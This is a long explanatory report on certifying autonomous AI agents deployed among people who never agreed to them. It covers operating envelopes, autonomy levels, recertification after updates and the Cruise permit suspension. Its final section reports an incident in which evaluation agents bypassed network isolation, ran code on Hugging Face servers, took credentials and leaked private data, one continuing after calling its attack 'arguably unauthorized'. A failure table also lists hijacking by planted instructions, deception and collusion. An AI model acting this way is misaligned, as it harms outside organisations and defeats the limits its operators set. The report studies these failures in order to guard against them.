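# Certifying autonomous AI agents before they are deployed among other users

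## What certification means for an agent among other users

Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a defined system meets stated requirements within a stated scope. Airliners need certification before they carry passengers, and in Europe so does every new model of car. Researchers and regulators now ask whether AI agents should need it too. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. It may write and run software, book travel or fly a parcel across town, and it often works in places it shares with people who have no connection with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that deploying such systems become a "governed stage", with criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing them.

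*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces certification to the guilds of 12th-century European cities, where membership vouched for a craftsman's skill. Once machines took over part of the craftsman's work, they had to be certified too. Certifying an autonomous agent means assessing both the product and its skill, because the agent is a product that does a job in which people used to exercise judgement.

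### Agents, shared environments and other users

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. Fisher and colleagues separate a system's level of autonomy (how little a person supervises it) from its scope (how much it handles by itself). A vacuum cleaner that steers around chairs has a narrow scope, which widens if it also decides when to clean. Designers often trade level against scope, since a machine that has less to do can more safely work unsupervised.

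An agent's operator is whoever runs it. A shared environment is a physical or digital setting in which the agent's actions affect people or systems that the operator does not control. Other users are the people, organisations and agents in that environment who have no agreement with the operator. These definitions can be hard to apply to particular cases.

A coding agent in a sealed sandbox, a computer system with no route out, is still an agent because it picks its own steps, edits files and runs tests. But everything it can touch belongs to its operator, and there are no other users. A certifier who cared only about other users would just need to check that the sandbox is sealed.

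Giving the same agent an internet connection makes its environment shared, because it can now post on forums and send requests to servers that strangers run. Its model and skills have not changed, so a certifier could not detect the difference by studying the model alone. A certificate therefore has to apply to an operating envelope, which is the documented combination of model, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting for which the agent is approved. NIST draws a slightly different boundary. Its notice concerns agents that can affect "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself. This includes an agent that wipes its operator's private archive, even though that may harm nobody else. NIST's list of an agent's counterparties is closer to the idea of other users, since it includes humans who are not using the agent directly, web services, machinery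 and other agents.

A delivery drone obviously shares its environment with others, but it may not be an agent. A drone that picks its own way around a crane and its own place to land makes many more choices than one that flies a pre-set route. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, allows automatic drones in all its categories of operation but keeps autonomous ones out of the "open" category, the most lightly regulated, because they need more thorough verification than that category provides for.

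A trading bot is a harder case. If it sells whenever a price falls below a fixed number, its programmer has made the choice in advance. Fisher and colleagues treat the thermostat as a limiting case of this kind, because one can ascribe to it the goal of a warm room, but its behaviour is so simple that the description adds nothing. A bot that reads the news, forms a plan and places a series of orders is an agent by any reasonable test. Both bots act in a shared environment because their orders move prices for everyone, so even software that isn't an agent can endanger other users. Other traders have agreed to the rules of the exchange but have no agreement with the bot's operator. They therefore count as other users, though they knew more about the risks than a pedestrian under a drone does.

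### What a certificate is, and what it is not

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which classifies assessments by who performs them. The first party supplies the product, the second party has an interest in using it, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. The standard defines certification as third-party attestation, in which an independent body issues a statement that the product fulfils specified requirements. When the maker issues the statement about its own product, it is called a declaration, though the American car industry usually calls it self-certification.

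ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers and the public among the organisations that represent user interests, which makes them second parties. Their vocabulary has no term for second-party attestation, so, read strictly, it has no name for a government's approval of a product. Defining certification as a finding by "a body entitled to make it" avoids this problem and covers both aviation authorities and private certifiers.

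A licence, which is permission to operate, is one of several things loosely called certification. *Airworthiness*, a guide to aircraft certification, explains that a type certificate approves a design but does not by itself authorise anybody to fly an aircraft of that design. The two are combined when the law forbids release without a certificate, and *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), accordingly describes licensing as mandatory certification before release. They remain separate decisions, because an authority could accept that an agent meets every requirement and still refuse permission to run it, for instance because its operator has no insurance.

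An auditor gathers information about a product or organisation and evaluates how far it meets requirements set beforehand. The auditor may then deliver a report full of caveats, but a certifier has to decide whether to grant certification.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer normally writes it. It may be the most important document the certifier reviews, but it remains the applicant's argument until someone with authority accepts it.

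A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of tasks. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) complain that existing agent benchmarks yield generic scores, while a regulated firm needs to know whether the agent obeys particular rules. They describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the real process. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured romanisation rule dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. This is a single anecdote from researchers who are proposing their own certification framework, but a general test of language ability probably would not have caught the fault, and they point out that the bank would have been liable for the missed matches. They propose instead a certificate tied to one version of an agent,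 with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

Even a sound certificate offers less assurance than people tend to assume. ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

### From requirement to withdrawal

Certification follows much the same steps for any product. It begins with a requirement, which ISO/IEC define as a need or expectation "that is stated", so a certifier cannot fail an agent on a rule that no one wrote down. This first step is often the weakest for new technology. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, describe an impasse over large drones, in which designers want clear rules before they build, while regulators want to examine a finished system before they say whether it is certifiable.

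The next step is to gather evidence from tests, inspections and audits. A log of an agent's actions may not be enough, because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system acted as well as what it did. For example, a self-driving car might speed because it has the wrong limit stored or because it is briefly avoiding a crash, and these are different faults, if they are faults at all. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, likewise asks certifiers to check not only that an agent finishes the task but also that it stays within its authorised limits and leaves a reviewable record.

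The next step is judgment, which the standard splits into a review of whether the evidence is adequate and a decision on whether it shows that the requirement is met. Fisher and colleagues call certification a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Unlike a scientist, who can leave a question open for years, the certifier must sign or refuse on the evidence in the file.

A certificate has a defined scope. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate*, an American aircraft's certificate includes its design, its operating limitations, and any other conditions that the aviation rules prescribe. An operator who flies outside those limits cannot rely on the certificate for protection.

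The next stage is surveillance, which means repeating parts of the assessment for as long as the certificate is to stay valid. In American aviation, the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers that hold certificates to report listed kinds of failure, malfunction and defect. According to the National Academies, the Federal Aviation Administration also issues airworthiness directives to correct unsafe conditions it detects in aircraft it has already certified.

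If problems arise, a certifier can suspend or withdraw certification. Suspension is temporary and may apply to only part of the certification's scope. Partial suspension would suit software well because a certifier could stop an agent from making payments while still allowing it to browse.

### Three approval models

Regulators can arrange the same links very differently, as aircraft and cars show. For an aircraft type, the outside judgement comes first. The U.S. Code's section on type certificates requires the FAA's Administrator to find that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The FAA makes separate findings about the design, the organisation that will build copies of it and, for most civil operations, the individual aircraft.

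Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a national authority certifies a vehicle type, and the manufacturer certifies that each vehicle conforms to it. The authority can withdraw its approval. The regulation also requires member states to regularly spot-check vehicles already on the market. The earlier procedure relied mainly on tests of prototypes, according to the German car industry association VDA.

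In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that the car complies, and no authority approves it. Under the U.S. Code's *49 USC 30115*, the manufacturer may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would have given it reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the federal road safety agency then buys new vehicles from dealers, pays independent laboratories to test them, investigates apparent failures and presses for recalls.

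A regulator who relies on spot checks after deployment cannot be sure of testing the same AI agent that people used the week before, because its operator can change it overnight, for all customers or for some. A car from a dealer's lot, by contrast, is a fair sample of the cars other people are driving.

### People who never agreed

Ordinary product approval is meant to protect the buyer. Someone who buys a bad kettle chose it, has a contract with the shop and can return it. Someone who receives forty messages from another person's agent has none of these protections, and very likely does not know that an agent sent them. Other users also cannot read the agent's terms of use, and doing so would help them little because the terms bind the operator and its customers.

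Drone regulators have thought most carefully about people who are not part of an operation. Under EASA's *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?*, people count as involved only if they have explicitly consented, have received instructions and safety precautions, and are free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice printed on an event ticket does not count as consent. The driver of a car beneath a drone is uninvolved, and is at risk even if nothing falls, because the drone may distract them. In Britain, the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* makes protecting uninvolved people the primary focus of drone operations.

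By that standard, almost everyone an agent meets online is uninvolved. A warning in a website's footer that automated systems may contact its members doesn't change this, just as the notice on a ticket doesn't. A drone operator can see on a map who lives under the route, but the people a web agent affects may be anywhere. Web agents mostly can't cause direct physical injury. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give robots' capacity to do so as a reason they warrant special attention, and recommend mandatory testing and certification for AI systems with bodies.

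Pedestrians never consented to cars, and nobody can collect consent from every person a car might hit. Certification addresses this problem by having a public body decide on everyone's behalf what risk is tolerable. Patchett and colleagues describe acceptable safety in aviation as a level of risk that society is willing to bear. The market will not settle this on its own, because the operator hears from its customers and seldom from anyone else. Customers' interests are sometimes opposed to other people's. For example, an agent that wears down a seller with false deadlines saves its customer money and may earn an excellent review.

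Replacing the human also leaves a gap in the older rules. Patchett and colleagues distinguish an aircraft that is "safe to fly" from one that is "flown safely". Certification of manned aircraft has covered the first without examining the pilot's decisions, and the pilot's skill and the operating rules have covered the second. When software makes those decisions, they go unexamined unless someone examines the software's decision-making.

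### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company plans to offer the public an agent that buys things. A customer types a request, such as a second-hand washing machine for under 250 euros, delivered by Friday. The agent browses shops and marketplaces, fills in forms, writes to sellers and pays. The company expects 1,000,000 tasks a month. This example is imaginary, but agents can already shop for goods, according to a NIST statement quoted in CDO Magazine.

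The customers have accepted the company's terms, but the other users have not. These include the private seller who gets the messages, rival buyers who want the same washing machine, and sales agents with which the purchasing agent may haggle. A marketplace where the customer holds an account is also one of the other users, because it has an agreement with the customer but not with the company.

The agent's four activities carry different risks. Browsing has few lasting effects, but submitting a form can create an account or a binding order, a message reaches a stranger, and a payment may be hard to recover. *Delegation Rights* argues for certifying agents task by task, so that permission to compare listings never includes permission to pay. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks would probably not appear in a trial of several hundred purchases, but at about a million tasks a month it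 would occur about ten times a month.

A certifier with this agent's file on the desk would have to answer at least these questions:

- What exactly does the certificate cover, and which changes to the agent, or to the websites it visits, bring it to an end?
- Which harms to sellers, marketplaces and rival buyers count, including those too small or too scattered for any one of them to notice?
- How many of each, in a million tasks, are few enough?
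- What may the agent write to a seller, and what must it never write, in terms so precise that two examiners would judge the same message alike?
- If the agent can act differently on two runs of the same request, what do trial purchases prove about the next million?
- May the company start at a tenth of the volume while evidence is still coming in, or depart from a rule if it offers some other protection?
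- Who is competent to sign, and independent enough for the seller to trust the signature?

Whether the company should be free to launch without any certificate is a question for legislators.

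## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

Before examining the purchasing agent, the certifier must decide what the certificate will cover. It could cover the AI model, the agent built on that model, the agent together with its permissions, safeguards and setting (its operating envelope), or the management system of the company behind the agent. That choice determines which later changes put the certificate in doubt.

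An example shows why it matters what a certificate covers. A firm uses a language model to draft replies to its customers, and an employee reads, corrects and sends each one. Six months later, the firm lets the same model send the replies itself and open customers' attachments. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, have not changed. But a customer can now receive a mistaken email before anyone at the firm has seen it, and an attachment can contain text that an attacker wrote to steer the model.

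### Four things a certifier could approve

A certificate for the model would stay valid through the switch, so it would do little to protect the people who receive the emails. Model tests are still useful because a certifier who knows that a model rarely invents facts has less to check later. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, treats such results as an input to a claim about a deployed agent, never as a substitute for one.

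A certificate for an agent also covers its tools, so adding tools for sending mail and opening files makes it a different agent, which the certificate doesn't cover. But if the firm keeps the same tools and replaces a test mailbox with one holding 40,000 customer addresses, the certificate still applies because the agent hasn't changed, even though the danger is much greater.

Companies can already have their AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Hsu and colleagues consider it the closest existing regime to what agents need, but point out that it does not certify how any particular agent behaves. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, separates whether a company followed the right procedures from whether a given system may run in a given place. The firm in the example could rightly keep its ISO certificate through the switch if it followed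 its own procedure for assessing the change. That is some reassurance, because every recertification scheme relies on operators to notice and report their changes.

An envelope for the drafting agent would list a tool that writes to the drafts folder, no permission to send, and an employee who reads each message. Letting the agent send messages would violate two of those conditions, and attachments would add an untested source of input, so the certificate would lapse as soon as the firm made the change. Hsu and colleagues, who grade actions by how easily someone can undo them, rate drafting for a person as "fully reversible" and contacting outsiders as "hard to reverse".

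Certifying the envelope is expensive because a hundred firms that buy the same email product would need a hundred certificates, though they could share much of the evidence. The envelope is still the best of the four for a certificate meant to protect other users, because only it records whom the agent can reach and with what powers.

### From the road to the web

Carmakers already use something close to an envelope, called the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which the makers of an automated driving system intend it to work, such as types of road, speeds, weather and time of day. A driverless taxi whose domain is dry city streets should not drive on a motorway in snow, even if it might cope well. It also needs to detect that it is leaving its domain and then do something safe, such as pulling over.

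Hsu and colleagues borrow the idea for agents but find it too narrow on its own, because an agent can do much more than carry passengers between two points. They describe a deployment on four axes: how much the agent does without a person, the domain it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. Each entry can be tested. The domain claim fails if the agent keeps working after leaving its domain, and the controls claim fails if a documented control is missing from the running system.

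Tuan and Sanyal define an envelope as a set of permitted actions, subject areas, safety properties, regulatory rules and a level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that checks suspicious transactions may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them. An execution complies only if every step satisfies every part of the envelope.

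A certifier concerned with other users needs at least five more concrete entries: tools, credentials, network reach, spending limits and counterparties. Tools and credentials need separate entries because the same payment tool is far more dangerous with a company's bank login than with a single-use card number. Network reach limits where an agent can act, as geographic limits do for a car. Spending needs a cap on the total as well as on each purchase, because a fault could otherwise repeat a small permitted payment thousands of times. Operators usually think about their own customers, so counterparties are the easiest entry to leave out.

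An envelope for the purchasing agent might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Entry | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software | One named model version, with the prompt and control software on file | Any other version, including one that the supplier substitutes |
| Tools | Browser, form filler, messaging, payment | Running downloaded code, creating other agents |
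| Credentials | The customer's marketplace account for the length of one task, a single-use card number | The customer's email account, any bank login |
| Network reach | 400 listed shops and marketplaces | All other sites, including links that sellers send |
| Spending | The customer's limit, never above 500 euros a task, and 2 million euros a day for all customers together | Deposits, subscriptions, purchases on credit |
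| Counterparties | Shops, private sellers, and sales agents that identify themselves as software | Sellers who have asked not to hear from automated buyers |
| Messages | Four to a seller in one task, 20 a day to a seller from all customers together | Contact outside the marketplace's own message system |
| Safeguards | Customer confirms payments above 100 euros, software separate from the model enforces every cap, full log | Operation with any of these switched off |
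| Volume | 1,000,000 tasks a month | Anything more |
| At the boundary | Stop, release any reserved item, tell the customer | Looking for a way round the limit |

The second message limit is there because a private seller with a cheap washing machine might hear from 300 customers' agents on the same morning, each well within its own limit of four. Only the company can cap the total, because no one else can see it.

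### Certifying the level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate for one property of an agent, its autonomy, which is how far it acts without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its agency. Agency here means the capacity to act, which grows with the agent's tools. For example, an agent that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy but very little agency.

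Their five levels depend on the role left to the user:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any point.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take the controls.
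- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires consent.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The purchasing agent is at level 4 if the customer must confirm larger payments. It would move to level 5 if the company removed that step and gave the customer no other say in its decisions.

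The certificate sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment. To obtain one, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, privately deployed for testing, and an "autonomy case". The autonomy case is an argument, modelled on the safety case, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, runs its own private tests. It then issues the certificate or sends the developer back to revise the agent or the argument. The certificate is stored with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

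A change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates more situations where the agent may need to ask for approval. The developer then repeats the procedure, with a faster route for minor updates.

One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then gradually add user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. This works for a competent agent. An agent that never consults anybody and often fails would not reach level 5 by this method, though it may be the one strangers have most reason to worry about.

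A larger difficulty is that the levels describe the relationship between an agent and its user, and the seller of the washing machine is neither. A level 2 agent whose user loves haggling could pester her more than a level 5 agent with a message cap. Requiring the user's approval also doesn't always make an agent much safer. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that earns money alone and one that needs a single click to do so carry similar risks.

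Hsu and colleagues propose setting an agent's autonomy level partly from its approval logs, using how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also suggest inserting harmless wrong proposals to test whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent moves up a level whatever its settings are. An autonomy certificate would therefore be useful as part of an envelope but a weak replacement for one.

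### Dynamic certification

Feng and colleagues' procedure starts again when something changes. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) want certifiers to expect revision from the beginning. The certifier would approve a list of pairs, each combining a use and a context, and add or remove pairs as evidence comes in. They compare this with how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, first for limited uses under close oversight and later for broader ones.

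The process begins with a model that describes the system's modules and what each does, the contexts the system should handle, what behaviour counts as success in each context, and the variations in its surroundings it should tolerate. Engineers can revise any of these four parts, including the design itself, at any stage.

Testing then has three stages, and a system can return to an earlier one. In early-phase testing, engineers check the modules and build simulation models in the laboratory. In transitional testing, the system works in real settings under heavy supervision, and testers put it in difficult conditions to find out where it fails. Confirmatory testing is monitored deployment within the approved pairs, without further controls. Testers measure reliability and look for cases where the system works as designed but its users had a different idea of success. Supervisors can reduce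 the monitoring as they learn how the system behaves.

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone and a ground delivery robot. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it lands where it is, which is a hazard if the robot is there. They simplify the streets to a grid and describe the drone's movement as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. At each step the drone has a probability *p*₁ of losing its connection, and once it has landed it has a probability *p*₂ of getting it back. Software then computes the flight policy most likely to reach the goal without first landing on the robot.

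At first the designer knows little about either probability and assumes that they are equal. The drone then completes its mission at least about 93% of the time. (Failures include drones that never arrive, as well as collisions.) Later tests may show that the probabilities differ, in which case the designer returns to the first stage and computes the success rate for combinations of the two. The result could be a rule that the drone may fly only where *p*₁ is at most 0.15. The suburbs might meet that limit, but in the city, where buildings weaken the signal, the company would need a better radio or more signal towers.

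Rooftop landing sites would also solve the problem, because the drone could wait on a roof until it is safe to cross to the next one. A suitable policy would then succeed whatever the two probabilities are. But the wait may be very long, so the designer might have to add battery charge to the model.

The example is a calculation on a grid, with no test flights, but it shows how a certifier can turn a vague worry about cities into a measurable condition. The purchasing agent could progress in the same way, from comparing prices at large shops to haggling with private sellers.

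The transitional stage would be awkward to run on a marketplace, however. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest testing the drone in a large industrial park with little public traffic, but the difficult conditions on a marketplace are mostly other people. Unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, a seller whom testers pick because she is likely to confuse the agent has not consented to the test. Testers could recruit paid sellers or build a mock marketplace, but either would make the test less realistic.

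### Which changes reopen approval

On the strictest view, any change to an agent ends its certificate. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate lapses with any change to the code, the model or the rule base, and expires after a set period even if nothing changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposed framework for overseeing agents, would suspend an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. Ordinary change control would otherwise miss the release, because it does not count as a change inside the operator's own organisation.

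A change to a model's weights is the clearest reason to review its certificate. Flaherty reports in *Getting to trust AI* that the FAA classes a typical aviation model as "machine-learned" rather than learning, because its engineers fix the parameters before use. A system that keeps learning in service has no fixed function to certify. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when operators rent a model over the internet, the provider may change it without notice. It advises operators to fix the model's identifier, log it with every decision and replay a set of recorded scenarios at each update.

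A prompt is much easier to change than a model's weights, and changing it can affect an agent's behaviour just as much. Adding "always get the lowest possible price" to the purchasing agent's instructions could alter every negotiation it conducts. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, lists the model, prompts, information sources, tools and the software that coordinates them as things that can change how an agent behaves.

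Hsu and colleagues would void an approval when a new tool gives an agent a more consequential class of action, such as moving funds, or when the operator removes a critical safeguard. Letting the agent read prices from one more shop would not void the approval, though the shop would still need to be added to the list of sites. A new safeguard also deserves a check, since a filter that blocks suspicious messages might also block a seller's reply and leave her holding an item for a buyer who has gone.

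Restoring an agent's old version does not always undo a change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an agent's memories, search indexes and learned skills can preserve the influence of an update after engineers have removed the updated code. A certifier who orders a company to go back to the approved version should therefore ask what the agent has stored since the change.

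The arrival of many other agents is the hardest change to catch, because it happens without any action by the company. Hsu and colleagues say that new paths of delegation between agents void an approval, but this covers only agents that the operator has connected. Other people's agents can fill a marketplace without any such connection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals mainly with robots, makes the more general point that a claim about a deployment can lapse without an obvious failure. The relevant changes it lists include new users, new ways of interacting and newly discovered hazards.

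Suppose a purchasing agent is tested when software answers for 2% of sellers, and a year later software answers for 60%. Tests with people who take hours to reply provide little evidence of how the agent will behave when it trades offers with another program every second. The certificate could require a review once software answers for a set share of counterparties, perhaps 10%, but the company would then have to measure that share.

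### Changes approved in advance

To avoid examining every update from scratch, the FDA lets medical device makers specify future modifications in a predetermined change control plan, as *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) explains. The EU's AI Act similarly does not require reassessment for changes that result from learning if the developer set them out in the initial conformity assessment. A developer of the purchasing agent might declare, for example, that it will retrain the model every quarter to recognise new kinds of listing and change nothing else.

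Such a plan is useful only if there is evidence that an update stayed within it. Usama and Qadir propose that, before training, the developer commits to a region of inputs where behaviour is supposed to change, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the definition so that nobody can change the region later. After training, the old and new models process the same traffic. Every decision that differs outside the declared region counts as leakage, and the update receives a certificate if leakage is below a set limit.

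A cap on the total amount of change is not a substitute, because it can reject an update that changes only the decisions it was meant to change. Let *m* be the share of traffic inside the region, *a* the share of decisions that change inside it and *b* the share that change outside. The total share of changed decisions is *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*. In one of their updates, *m* was 8.9% and *a* was 23.7%, so the intended change alone affected 2.1% of all decisions. A regulator with a 2% cap would have had to reject that update even if *b* had been zero.

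They then measured real updates, mostly on multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. When they retrained models for a particular field or policy with LoRA, a common method that needs little compute, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. Accuracy scores can hide the changes outside it. After medical and legal updates to their two main models, accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, but 7–13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong.

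The remedy was to train the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on a sample of ordinary prompts. With this training, a few hundred to a few thousand samples were enough to certify several kinds of update at no more than 5% leakage. But this worked only for outputs that resemble decisions. In open-ended chat, merely grouping requests differently on the hardware changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies, and no update could be certified.

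### Withdrawal: Cruise in California

An approval can also end because the authority learns something new about the system or its maker. On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) immediately suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi subsidiary, to deploy its vehicles and to test them without a driver. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The department had determined that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. It also cited conduct that made testing on public roads an unreasonable risk, and a practice that required immediate suspension to protect people on the road.

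The suspension followed a collision in San Francisco on 2 October that seriously injured a pedestrian. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports that a car with a human driver had hit her first and thrown her into the path of another vehicle. According to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*, the DMV acted because of safety concerns and because Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

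The department set no end date for the suspension and told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. It left in place a third permit, for testing with a safety driver. In this report's terms, the department narrowed the operating envelope to driving with a person who could take the wheel.

The suspension came three weeks after the collision, even though the collision happened on a city street and injured someone. An authority overseeing a web agent would depend even more on the operator's honesty, because the operator holds the logs and the people affected may not know that software was involved. Misreporting should therefore be a separate ground for withdrawal, as it is in California.

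The DMV's jurisdiction over driverless cars also overlaps with that of the California Public Utilities Commission, according to San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city had earlier asked the commission to impose safety requirements before it allowed driverless services to expand. Where several bodies and companies rely on an approval, all of them need to know when it ends. Saparning proposes publishing suspensions and revocations in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. A marketplace could then check the purchasing agent's status before accepting its order.

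### Is frequent recertification workable?

The obvious objection is the amount of work this would take. Hsu and colleagues cite the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform, and the payments company Stripe, whose platform connects an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. No certifier could examine every new combination from scratch. Delay can also be dangerous, since an operator that must wait six weeks for approval may put off fixing a security hole.

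The usual reply is to scale the review to the change. Aviation has a precedent in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use in certification work. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a changed tool needs requalification only if the change affects how its outputs relate to the certification objectives. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes that developers analyse the impact of every safety-relevant change. Minor changes might then need only targeted retests, while a change to core behaviour could require re-evaluating the whole system.

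*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) shows how a certifier might automate part of the decision to recertify. When the pool of tools available to an agent changes, a lightweight check runs a fixed set of requests through the agent's search component and compares the shortlists of tools it produces before and after the change. The certifier repeats the full certification only if the shortlists have drifted beyond a threshold. In one trial, harmless additions took the pool from 300 tools to 1,300, and certified performance fell from 0.19 to 0.17 under one kind of test and from 0.22 to 0.19 under another. A decline this gradual suits a threshold, but the trial used a single set of tools and did not test malicious additions.

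For large platforms, Hsu and colleagues would examine the shared controls once, including a ceiling on what any agent there can do, and let each agent's approval refer back to them. This would save considerable work but also create considerable risk, because a breach of the ceiling voids every approval that depends on it. Other schemes rely on scheduled checks or expiry dates. AIUC-1, a private certification standard for agents, uses regular retests, and Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility of approvals that expire automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews them based on new evidence.

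Scaled review is the only form of recertification that could keep up with software, but it depends on someone recognising which changes are minor. Usama and Qadir's results are a reason not to take the developer's word for this, because the updates they studied were described as narrow but had broad effects. New weights should trigger at least a sample of tests, even when the release notes describe only minor changes. For the purchasing agent, a certifier could easily check whether an update had changed its decisions to pay or walk away. Its messages to sellers are open-ended text, for which Usama and Qadir could not certify any update, so someone would have to judge a fresh sample of them each time the model changed.

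## How agents harm others in a shared environment

An operating envelope records what an agent may do. The certifier then has to work out how the agent could harm somebody, either inside the envelope or by leaving it. In 2026 two AI companies and a British government institute published accounts of agents that had acted against real people and organisations. Together with earlier research on groups of agents, those accounts suggest ten failures to look for. A single agent can cause any of the first five, while the other five involve several agents, which may belong to different companies and may all be working as intended.

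| Failure | What goes wrong | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding authorised scope | The agent takes a step that its operator never permitted | Trials on tasks that nobody can complete within the rules, with a record of every attempt to get round them |
| Mistaking a real system for a test | The agent treats real people or systems as props in an exercise | Trials with conflicting signs of whether the setting is real, and proof that network controls isolate the tests |
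| Side effects on outsiders | The agent finishes its task and leaves the cost with someone else | A count of the messages, accounts, reservations and requests that each task leaves on other people's systems |
| Deceiving people | Someone relies on a false statement from the agent | A comparison of what the agent told people with what its logs show |
| Hijacking | Instructions planted in a page or message redirect the agent | Trials with hostile text in listings, replies and files, and a list of what a successful attacker could do with the agent's permissions |
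| Miscoordination | Agents with compatible aims get in each other's way | Trials with several copies, and with other companies' agents |
| Congestion | Agents together demand more from a service than it can supply | Load tests at the full expected number of agents, including just after an outage |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate at somebody else's expense | Prices and messages from long trials among buyers' and sellers' agents |
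| Cascades | One agent's error or discovery spreads to the rest | Trials that give one agent false information and count how many others act on it |
| Identical errors | Copies of one model fail in the same way at the same time | The share of failures that recur across runs, and the share of agents in the setting that use the same model |

### Exceeding authorised scope

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. The agents bypassed both restrictions and began looking for answers to their test on other organisations' systems. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data and credentials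 for the company's messaging platform. Some agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Another agent had already gained control of part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. According to The Jerusalem Post, two outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, found that more than 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach.

The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. A certifier who tests an agent only on tasks with a legitimate solution could easily miss this behaviour. To reveal it in the purchasing agent, a certifier could request something no seller can supply, such as a working washing machine for 20 euros by this evening.

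Looking for malice would not have helped much either. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Some agents did question in their written reasoning whether they had permission. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal.

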